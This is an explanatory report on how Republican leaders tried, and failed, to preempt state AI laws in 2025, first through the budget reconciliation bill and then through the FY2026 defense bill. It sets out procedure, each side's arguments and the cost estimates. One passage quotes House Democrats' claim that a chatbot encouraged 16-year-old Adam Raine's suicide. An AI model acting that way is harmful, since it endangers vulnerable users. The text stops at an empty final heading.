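# The failed attempt to preempt state AI laws through the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act

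## Preemption, the defense bill and the first defeat in the Senate

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives, backed by President Donald Trump's White House, tried to use the annual defense bill to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). They dropped the attempt on 2 December, and nine days later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A similar measure had already failed in Congress that year, when senators voted 99-1 on 1 July to remove it from a budget bill.

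*State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (Axios, 2025) reported that 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted more than 75 AI measures between January and late June 2025. State AI laws already covered a range of subjects. Colorado had told developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, Utah required certain businesses to disclose when a customer was dealing with generative AI, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act protected singers against imitations of their voices. Supporters of federal action call these differing state rules a patchwork.

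### Preemption, standards and moratoriums

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Usually Congress writes a federal standard, a single set of national rules that overrides state rules. Congress can also set a minimum and leave room for stronger state protections, as it did in the Clean Air Act.

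A moratorium leaves state statutes on the books but bars anyone from enforcing them for a fixed number of years, with no federal rule to replace them in the meantime. While it lasts, it affects companies much as a federal standard replacing state law would. The difference is considerable for someone harmed by an AI system, who could at least invoke the federal standard.

Lawyers do not quite agree on whether a moratorium alone counts as preemption. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued in *Policy analysis* that preemption requires the federal government to commit to policies of its own in the area it takes over, so a moratorium looked like a fallback for a Congress unable to agree on any. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, granted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption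 of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that it was not preemption in the traditional sense, but argued that in practice it would have overridden state authority just as broadly. In the political debate, people mostly use "preemption" for both moratoriums and traditional preemption.

### Sixty votes or fifty

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Congress has enacted one every year for more than six decades. Members expect this "must-pass" bill to become law, so they often attach unrelated measures to it.

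According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the House and Senate Armed Services Committees usually each draft a bill, and each chamber amends and passes its own version. Because both chambers must approve the same text, negotiators drawn mainly from the two committees then settle the differences, traditionally in a conference committee. The agreed text goes back to both chambers for a vote, and neither can amend it. In some years the committees' leaders skip the formal conference. For the fiscal 2022 act, according to the Congressional Research Service, they negotiated directly and released an agreed text on 7 December 2021, and the House passed it the same day. A member who opposes a measure in the final text can therefore vote against it only by voting against the whole defense bill.

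Ending debate on the NDAA in the Senate may take three-fifths of the members, normally 60 votes, as it does for most contested bills. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so reaching 60 required at least seven votes from the Democratic caucus.

Reconciliation, a budget procedure, removes that obstacle by letting the Senate pass a bill by simple majority if its provisions concern spending or revenue. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no budgetary effect, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to some other purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, judges whether a provision complies. In the spring of 2025, Republicans were assembling a reconciliation bill for Trump's tax and spending program, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. A measure against state AI laws could pass in it without any Democratic votes if Republicans could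 present it as a budget provision.

### From a think-tank paper to the House bill

The idea came from Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, who suggested it in a 2024 position paper. In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that June, Thierer (2024) asked for a "learning period moratorium" on burdensome new AI regulations. The model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access and online commerce for an initial three years. Congress made it permanent in 2016. Admirers credit that law and other hands-off policies of the 1990s for the growth of the internet economy.

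The 1998 act is a loose precedent because it dealt with one well-defined activity, taxation, while a ban on enforcing AI laws affects hiring, housing, health care and elections, where states have long made the rules. Zweifel-Keegan also pointed out that taxes on online sales are much more closely tied to interstate commerce, which Congress has the power to regulate, than AI development is.

The R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* records that Thierer did not write the bill text. The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text on a Sunday night in May 2025, in its part of the budget bill. It barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years from enactment. The drafters placed this ban in a section giving the Commerce Department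 $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Zweifel-Keegan inferred that they were preparing to argue, to satisfy the Byrd rule, that the government cannot buy good AI if a patchwork of state laws slows its spread. He added that critics would find this argument contrived.

The ban exempted generally applicable laws, so a state could still have enforced a requirement against an AI system if the requirement treated comparable systems without AI the same way. Ordinary consumer-protection and civil-rights statutes would have remained enforceable, but the Colorado act, which singles out AI, would not. In most of the 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws, those laws would have been only partly enforceable because they included special provisions on automated decisions. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted in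 *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could also have kept passing AI laws, but she doubted they would pass laws they could not enforce.

Before the floor vote, House Republicans reworded the moratorium to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, partly so that states could keep enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Taxes and spending drew far more attention than the moratorium, according to the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. But Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had already objected at a hearing on deepfakes. Until Congress passed a federal law, she said, "we can't call for a moratorium on these things."

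### The fight over broadband money

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, led work on the measure in the Senate. A flat ban on state enforcement would have struggled under the Byrd rule, so Cruz turned it into a condition on federal money. The text his committee released on 5 June added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, and offered the new money to states that refrained from regulating AI for ten years.

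BEAD is a $42.45 billion program of broadband grants to states, created by the 2021 infrastructure law. By June 2025 the Commerce Department had committed the whole sum to the states, but the states had not yet passed it on to the companies that would lay the cable. (Money left over after a state has paid for its construction projects is called non-deployment funds, which Trump's December executive order would later use.) The main dispute that month was whether Cruz's condition applied only to the new $500 million or also to the old $42.45 billion.

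Cruz called the arrangement voluntary, renamed it a "temporary pause" and insisted that existing grants were safe. In *The AI Moratorium*, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, agreed that the clause on new money covered only new money. But they noted that another clause amended the program's general rules on taking back grants and let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the pause, without saying which funds. A state that accepted a small share of the $500 million and later enforced a law covered by the pause, even by mistake, could have lost its entire broadband grant. They also thought that private companies could probably sue to block state enforcement, whatever the department did.

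Cantwell went further in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, arguing that even a state that wanted none of the new money would have to certify compliance before paying out its existing BEAD funding. Her example was Utah, which had an AI disclosure law and a $317 million grant that it had not yet passed on to builders.

The parliamentarian cleared the text, then reopened her review. On 27 June Senate Democrats announced her ruling that the provision could stay as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, as Axios reported in *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). The two sides still disagreed about what the text would do, and the final version partly supported each. As printed in the Congressional Record (2025), it applied the pause only to states that took new money, which answered Cantwell's point about Utah. For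 those states, however, the clause on withdrawing grants was still not limited to the $500 million.

### The compromise and its collapse

By then the greater danger to Cruz came from other Republicans. Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky signed a letter asking the majority leader, John Thune, to drop the measure, and The Texas Tribune counted Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the measure's firmest opponents. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed it. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strip the provision, four Republican votes would be enough to pass the motion.

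Over the last weekend of June, Cruz struck a deal with Blackburn. Their amendment cut the pause from ten years to five and gave examples of laws states could still enforce: those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last example was meant to protect the ELVIS Act and the Nashville music business that backed it.

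A state could enforce the laws covered by these carve-outs against AI only if it did so "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI warned that the phrase would lead to lawsuits and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which supported the moratorium, thought the longer list made those laws more likely to survive. Both may be right, since naming child safety in the statute would have helped a state in court, but a law written to restrain chatbots burdens them by design, and judges would have had to decide case by case how much burden was undue.

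Blackburn withdrew within about a day. On the night of Monday 30 June she joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole section, saying that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". This was close to her position in May, when she opposed a moratorium before a federal law was in place.

### What the 99-1 vote measured

Cruz withdrew the compromise after four in the morning on 1 July, during an all-night series of votes on amendments. He first told the Senate that it would have "passed easily", that Trump had thought it a terrific agreement, and that "outside interests" had killed it. He named China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, but not the Republican governors. He said many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves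 no record of how anyone voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call.

The amendment passed 99-1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium (Senate Press Gallery floor log, 2025). Cruz voted to remove his own measure, Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

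The tally is a poor guide to how many senators objected to overriding state AI laws. With the compromise gone, the bill contained the older ten-year version, without Blackburn's carve-outs. Its supporters could no longer win, and voting to keep it would have put them on record against their own governors and against parents who blamed chatbots and social media for their children's deaths. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, wrote that the measure failed because of how Cruz's side had crafted it to fit reconciliation, not because nearly all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws.

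The real margin was probably a few votes. Judging by senators' public positions before the weekend, Blackburn was one of four firm Republican opponents. Without her, a motion to strip the measure stood at about 50-50, and a tied amendment fails, as three others did that night. This count is rough, because Susan Collins of Maine also ended up supporting the amendment to strike, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, and other Republicans had doubts they never had to act on. Nobody can check Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed easily, but if one senator's change of mind could sink the measure, it had far more support than the single vote it received.

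The Senate passed the budget bill later that day, 51-50, and Trump signed it on 4 July without an AI moratorium. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House committee where the moratorium had started, promised to keep working for it: "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end." Outside reconciliation, preemption would need 60 votes in the Senate. In November the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said it might be added to the defense bill.

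## The case for blocking state AI laws through the defense bill

Scalise made that remark to Punchbowl News, a Washington political newsletter, on Monday 17 November 2025, when he said House leaders were "looking at" the NDAA. They were starting late, because the House and Senate had already passed their defense bills without any preemption language, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the idea. Negotiators hoped to settle the final text before Thanksgiving (27 November), according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*.

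Trump endorsed the plan on Truth Social the next day. He demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", according to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reported that he also said Congress could do this in a way that "protects children AND prevents censorship". The summer moratorium had contained no federal standard.

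David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the drive with Scalise. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that the main targets were rules emerging in New York and California (*Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry*, 2025). Cruz, who had promised to try again after the summer, circulated language in Congress with Scalise (Adams, *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*, 2025). House Speaker Mike Johnson's role is less clear. In the first days, Jonathan Walter, a civil-rights advocate who opposed the measure, told StateScoop that neither Johnson nor Thune was doing much to promote it. By 1 December, House Republican leaders wanted it in the bill at Trump's request, and the argument had continued through the Thanksgiving recess (Everett, *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, 2025). That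 day the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said the proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet" (S&P Global, 2025).

Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state laws, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025). Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group was preparing for the 2026 midterms, not lobbying on the defense bill. But it was already targeting Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had written New York's AI safety bill as a state legislator, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*.

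### A provision without a text

Nobody released the wording of the NDAA provision while Congress was considering it. On 4 December, two days after Scalise gave up on adding it to the defense bill, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that it was still unclear what the text would have been.

There was probably no single draft. On 20 November, Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* cited several people as saying that proposals ranged from a "limited preemption model" to language mirroring California's new AI law, and that everything was still changing. The California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage risks from their most advanced models and to send the state summaries of certain assessments of catastrophic risk. A federal version could have kept those duties while stopping other states from adding their own. Bloomberg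 reported that some drafts would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. Politico reported that leaders were considering a package with online safety rules for children.

These options were narrower than the summer moratorium. Supporters needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Lima-Strong expected that winning those votes would require a narrower measure. Some coverage still used the moratorium's terms. S&P Global wrote that a "10-year pause" would save the government $600 billion, citing a trade group's estimate. The estimate covers ten budget years, but the trade group's paper does not say how long preemption would last.

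Without a text, supporters were arguing for preemption in general, and outsiders could not check whether the provision would do what supporters promised.

### The supporters' reasons

Scalise gave his reasons most fully on 2 December, just after conceding that the NDAA was the wrong place for the measure. He did not want states like California to "wreck the ability to innovate" in AI, as he thought Europe had done, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). Companies were investing $5 billion, $10 billion or $20 billion, he said, and "we want that money to be invested in America." He argued that a patchwork of state limits threatened that investment, so Washington should guarantee "an open marketplace".

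Few technology companies can afford to leave the California market. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that firms operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". By that reasoning, California legislators would be setting rules for people in Texas and Ohio who cannot vote them out. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* makes a legal version of this argument, based on the constitutional doctrine that limits how far states may burden commerce beyond their borders. Its approach would leave states free to police harmful uses of AI at home, such as fraud and discrimination.

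This complaint is in some tension with the one about a patchwork. If every company follows the strictest state's law, the country has one rulebook in practice, and the objection is to how strict it is. Differences between state laws add a separate cost only where one product cannot satisfy all of them, or where a company has to build and document several versions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned of this second problem in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), using a hypothetical company whose California and Texas offices might be unable to work together with the same AI tool.

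Supporters thought state AI laws would hurt small firms most. An article in Reason (2025) argued that companies with large legal departments can navigate "a byzantine maze of state-specific AI laws", while startups short of capital cannot. Politicians in both parties had said similar things. According to *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), by the startup advocacy group Engine, Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed an AI bill in 2025 because it put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups". Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's AI law, even endorsed a moratorium, as Thierer noted in his September testimony to Congress for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*.

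The concern for small firms is reasonable, since a compliance program costs a ten-person company proportionally more than it costs Google. But Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted preemption too, and they would have had less reason to fight state rules if those rules mainly protected them from competition. More likely, they expected the rules to be costly for them as well.

Trump wrote that without a federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race." A 2025 paper from the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, described a choice between "entrepreneurial freedom" and the "command-and-control policies of Europe". This argument works only if state laws slow American developers enough to matter. CCIA's paper lists beating China among the benefits of preemption but does not quantify that benefit.

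Trump also complained that some states were trying to embed "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in AI models, producing "Woke AI". The state law closest to this description was Colorado's act, which Crenshaw and Richards criticized for its "highly subjective" requirements on algorithmic discrimination. Trump's example, a Black George Washington, does not support his complaint. It refers to images that Google's Gemini produced in February 2024, which no state had required and which predated the passage of Colorado's law.

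### How large the patchwork was

Supporters usually measured the patchwork of state AI laws by the number of bills introduced. Crenshaw and Richards cited more than 1,100 in 2025, and Sacks later cited 1,200 when he complained of fifty states going in fifty directions. But most bills fail, and many that pass impose no requirements on AI companies.

MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 1,208 bills introduced and 144 enacted over the whole year in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. CCIA used figures from July. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) used a Vanderbilt University database and was written for the Consumer Federation of America, which opposes preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* included only bills that could affect private companies developing or using AI.

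| Count for 2025 | Introduced | Enacted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 144 | Anything related to AI, including study groups and self-driving cars |
| CCIA, to July | 1,134 | 131 | AI bills listed by the National Conference of State Legislatures |
| Winters and Weiland, to August | 1,065 | 219 | All AI bills in the Vanderbilt database |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 | Bills that could affect private companies; the 20 include some awaiting a governor's signature |

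Of the 144 laws MultiState counted, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 applied only to government use of AI, and 27 imposed no requirements at all. Only 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, and most of those were narrow, such as rules on insurers' use of algorithms to deny medical care.

Winters and Weiland used their figures to dispute the claim that California was in charge. California ranked 12th in AI laws enacted, and states that Trump had won in 2024 accounted for 62% of the total. But their data stopped in August, before California's governor signed SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots that autumn. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), published the week of Trump's post, lists the 26 laws it had found that impose duties on private companies. Eight came from California and four from Texas, and no other state had more than two. Scalise therefore had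 some reason to single out California, though Texas, a Republican state, came second.

Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, looked at 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33, from 12 states, specifically regulated developers or businesses using AI. Hayden, who does not object to a well-drafted federal standard, concluded that states shared much the same concerns and were not each taking a different approach.

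States with similar concerns can still write different rules. Illinois and Nevada largely forbid AI from providing mental health care, while Utah gives providers of mental health chatbots a legal defense if they test and monitor their products, so a startup selling such a chatbot faces different law in different states. The Future of Privacy Forum also found that states disagreed on basic definitions, including what counts as a "frontier" model.

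In late 2025, some products did face a patchwork of state AI laws, but it was much smaller than the bill counts suggested. Supporters had a stronger case when they argued that it would grow. By MultiState's count, states enacted 99 AI laws in 2024, and the number of bills introduced almost doubled the next year.

### What the cost estimates measured

In a paper on 28 November, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, the largest figure in the debate. CCIA wrote the paper with the NDAA in mind. The group lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted.

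About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue. Wagener started with an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. He then multiplied each year's added output by 17.3%, the share of national output that the federal government usually collects. But Penn Wharton was estimating the effect of AI, not of preemption. In CCIA's table, Wagener credits the entire gain to preemption, as if state laws would otherwise prevent all of it for ten years. In the text, he claims only that "most" of the benefits would fall outside that period without preemption, and he gives no evidence for this weaker claim.

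The other $39 billion is savings on federal contracts. CCIA guessed that uniform rules would increase contractors' use of AI by 20%, and multiplied this by a 15% productivity gain taken from its own research. It then applied the resulting 3% saving to the $1.3 trillion that the government might spend on professional services over a decade. A year later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) observed that the savings still rested on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

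The Chamber of Commerce used an economic model from the firm REMI to estimate the national effects of rules like Colorado's AI act. The Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, had projected that the act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. The Chamber applied similar effects to the whole country. If the rules only slowed small businesses' investment in AI, it estimated a loss of 92,000 jobs. If they reduced productivity by 1%, as the institute projected for Colorado, it estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output.

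These figures depend heavily on the assumed fall in productivity, and the law had not yet taken effect. The exercise also provides little evidence about a patchwork, because it assumes the same rules in every state. A federal standard copied from Colorado's law would cost just as much in this model. No other state enacted a similar law in 2025.

The Chamber also reported that 65% of small businesses worried about the costs of conflicting state and local rules, and that a third would scale back their use of AI under rules like Colorado's and California's. This is evidence of widespread worry, but owners may not do what they said they would once a law is in force.

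Economists working for California estimated the cost of draft rules that would require businesses to notify people about automated decisions on matters such as loans, housing and jobs, and let them opt out. They estimated that compliance would cost $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year, and $835 million across the state. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argued that the total was too low because the economists had averaged in scenarios where only some of the 52,326 potentially affected businesses had to comply. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the work as if they were compliance officers. Claude and Grok gave higher estimates of first-year hours than the state, and ChatGPT gave a lower one, but Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic".

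The App Association (2025), which represents small software developers, cited an EU-funded study that put compliance at about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That figure is European and doesn't measure the cost of complying with American state laws. According to S&P Global, the association conceded elsewhere that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

None of these studies isolated the cost of the patchwork itself. That would require comparing what companies spend under differing state rules with what they would spend under a single, equally strict federal rule. The estimates from California and the Chamber suggest that strict AI rules could be expensive, which is an argument for lighter rules at any level of government.

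Opponents replied that the industry was thriving despite state regulation. The California Attorney General (2025) told congressional leaders on 21 November that California, which regulates technology extensively, was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. Trump's post unintentionally supported the opponents' argument, since it credited AI investment with making the US economy the "hottest" in the world at a time when states had already passed hundreds of AI laws.

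This reply is also limited, because Silicon Valley was established long before California regulated AI, and the most demanding state laws were either very new or, like Colorado's, not yet in force. The boom suggests that the prospect of state regulation had not scared investors away, but they might respond differently once those laws took effect.

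## The case against, and why the provision was dropped

Opponents of the NDAA provision had no text to read either, and many assumed it would repeat the summer moratorium. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wrote on X that a "ten year AI moratorium" would stop his state from "enacting important protections for individuals, children and families", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states to defer*. Nobody had announced how long the new preemption would last, but his objection did not depend on the ten-year figure, since a permanent federal standard would have bound Florida for longer.

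### Republicans on states' rights and child safety

In November, DeSantis called the federal measure "a subsidy to Big Tech", StateScoop reported. He had particular state laws in mind. On 4 December, two days after Scalise gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill, DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" for Florida that would restrict deepfakes, especially of minors, ban AI-provided therapy and give parents more oversight of their children's conversations with AI models.

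DeSantis combined two arguments, states' rights and child safety. The states' rights argument is about who should decide, so it applies just as well to a state that wants no AI rules at all. A strong enough federal law could address the concern about child safety, which is about what the rules should achieve. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, relied only on states' rights. She said states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else", in remarks quoted by The Washington Stand. Hawley, who had signed the June letter against the moratorium, called the NDAA provision "terrible" and said it "should remain OUT".

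The position of Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, is less clear. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* named her with DeSantis as a governor at odds with Trump on the issue. But she made her fullest arguments in the summer, when a statement from her office welcomed the 99-1 vote because states could now protect children from "completely unregulated AI". When The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked about the idea's return in the defense bill, her office replied, without repeating the objection, that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and wanted to beat China "and also protect Americans", Adams reported.

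### What state officials wanted to keep

On 25 November the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter from 36 attorneys general, representing 32 states, Washington, DC, and three US territories. Louisiana's attorney general signed, although Scalise and Johnson represent Louisiana in Congress. The signers listed state laws against deepfakes, voter deception, algorithmic rent-setting and spam calls, and argued that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new risks. A moratorium "would put us behind by tying states' hands", they wrote, as quoted in MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025). Forty attorneys general had opposed the summer moratorium, but this time the signers had only about a week to organize.

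State legislators had sent their own letter the day before. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* reports that 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states, signed it. The total soon passed 290. They wrote that AI would raise "consequential public policy questions" in the coming years, so states had to "retain the authority to act". They wanted to protect states' ability to pass new AI laws as well as the laws already in force.

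Utah is the best example of the opponents' argument that states can respond to AI faster than Congress. The state passed an AI disclosure law in 2024 and updated it in 2025 to cover mental health chatbots. Congress passed no comparable law in either year.

More than 200 organizations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the software maker Mozilla, signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). They claimed that under preemption a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". This claim was not true of the summer moratorium, which would have left ordinary consumer-protection and civil-rights laws in force.

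The groups' more careful argument was that those ordinary laws would become very hard to enforce. If a landlord's software rejects applicants because of their race, discrimination law applies, but someone first has to find out how the software decides. Some state AI laws require companies to disclose or assess this. Without those laws, the groups argued, regulators could rarely learn enough about an AI system to bring a case. Exempting general laws from preemption would not give regulators that information.

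In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Ross (2025), nine House Democrats wrote that 44 states had laws protecting everyone from deepfakes, and that a moratorium would "strip women and girls of existing protections". The effect would have depended on the wording. In May the House had exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, and Trump now said that Congress could preempt state laws while protecting children. A final text might have spared many of the deepfake laws, but opponents could not know whether it would.

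### Whether Congress had to write national rules first

The main dispute was whether Congress could remove state rules before writing national ones. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, argued that Congress should not keep states from "regulating the harms of AI" while it had passed no similar law of its own, Common Dreams (2025) reported. Blackburn had taken a similar position in the summer, when she wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework first, according to the Center for American Progress.

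On 26 November, more than 70 House Democrats, including Doris Matsui of California and Nancy Pelosi, wrote in a letter that the federal government had yet to enact "a single comprehensive AI safety or accountability law" (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They cited the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, which they said a chatbot had encouraged. They also argued that rules do not conflict with innovation, because people adopt a technology more readily when they trust the rules around it.

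As evidence, the Matsui group quoted technology companies on California's SB 53. Anthropic had endorsed it, Meta had called it "a positive step", and OpenAI had said it created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". These statements count against the claim that California was wrecking innovation, at least with SB 53. But OpenAI was praising the law as a step toward national rules, so it could still have wanted Congress to preempt the states.

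The group also cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The poll is good evidence that the public opposes having no rules. But as the letter describes it, the question did not distinguish federal rules from state ones, so people who wanted a single national standard could also have agreed.

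The Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning House Democrats, went further and called state laws "the only recourse" consumers had against AI's harms. That is an overstatement, because federal fraud and discrimination laws also apply to companies that use AI.

Supporters could reply that they were no longer asking for a bare moratorium, since Trump wanted a federal standard and some drafts contained one. Alex Bores, the New York legislator targeted by the industry's super PAC, told Tech Brew that the effort was "not a push for a federal standard" but a push to ban states from acting. Lima-Strong saw no federal standard coming soon, and noted that Republican leaders had shown little interest in major new rules for AI. Several drafts were circulating, so each side may have been right about some of them.

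A federal standard would not have satisfied every opponent, because some wanted states to be free to go further. California Attorney General Rob Bonta told congressional leaders that any federal AI law "should serve as a floor, not a ceiling". JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, also asked for national protections as a "regulatory floor".

Bonta's objection differs from Pallone's. A serious federal law would have met Pallone's complaint that Congress had done nothing, but Bonta would still have opposed it if it overrode stricter state laws. A federal floor was of little use to Scalise, because California could have kept the rules he objected to. Supporters could therefore hope to win over people who shared Pallone's concern by writing strong enough federal rules, but they could not satisfy Bonta without giving up preemption.

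### The defense bill as a vehicle

Some objections were to putting preemption in a defense bill. Public Citizen, in *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA*, called the plan "highly inappropriate" because the NDAA was "wholly distinct from tech regulation". Bonta asked Congress to concentrate on national defense and the welfare of service members. The Progressive Caucus surveyed its members, and a super-majority voted to oppose attaching any preemption language to the bill. The digital-rights group EFF, however, wrote that it would have the same concerns about a standalone bill or an executive order.

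The complaint that AI rules do not belong in a defense bill is weak on its own. That November, negotiators were also discussing housing policy and sanctions on Syria. Kraus (2026) found in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT had happened in the annual defense bill.

Opponents' complaint about secrecy was stronger. The Matsui group accused Republicans of "sidestepping public debate and bypassing the regular committee process". Most members would have seen the wording for the first time in the final agreement, with only a few days to read it and no chance to amend it.

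Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, made this complaint on 18 November at a House hearing on the risks of AI chatbots. The hearing was held by a subcommittee of Energy and Commerce, the committee that had written the original moratorium. According to Rev's transcript, *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, Trahan said she had "real difficulty in reconciling" the hearing with the Republican leadership's plan, and challenged her colleagues to say in public "what you are clearly pushing in private". She said the committee should discuss a moratorium if the Speaker's office was discussing one.

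### The Democrats' threat

Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the provision "a poison pill" on the night of 17 November and added, "we will block it". A poison pill is a measure so objectionable to some members that they will vote against a bill they would otherwise support.

Three days later Markey and Warren (2025), the Democratic senators from Massachusetts, asked their Democratic colleagues to commit to opposing any version of the NDAA that contained the measure. "Democrats have direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law," they wrote.

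Supporters needed seven Democratic votes, plus one more for each Republican they lost. The 47-member Democratic caucus could therefore have lost six members and still blocked the bill without Republican help. If the four Republicans who had most firmly resisted the moratorium in June had refused again, supporters would have needed 11 Democrats.

Using this power would have been politically damaging, because it meant voting against a defense bill that included a military pay raise. That is probably why Markey and Warren wanted commitments in advance. If Republican leaders believed the threat, they would leave the provision out and Democrats would never have to cast the vote. The two senators did not say how many colleagues had agreed.

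### How the attempt ended

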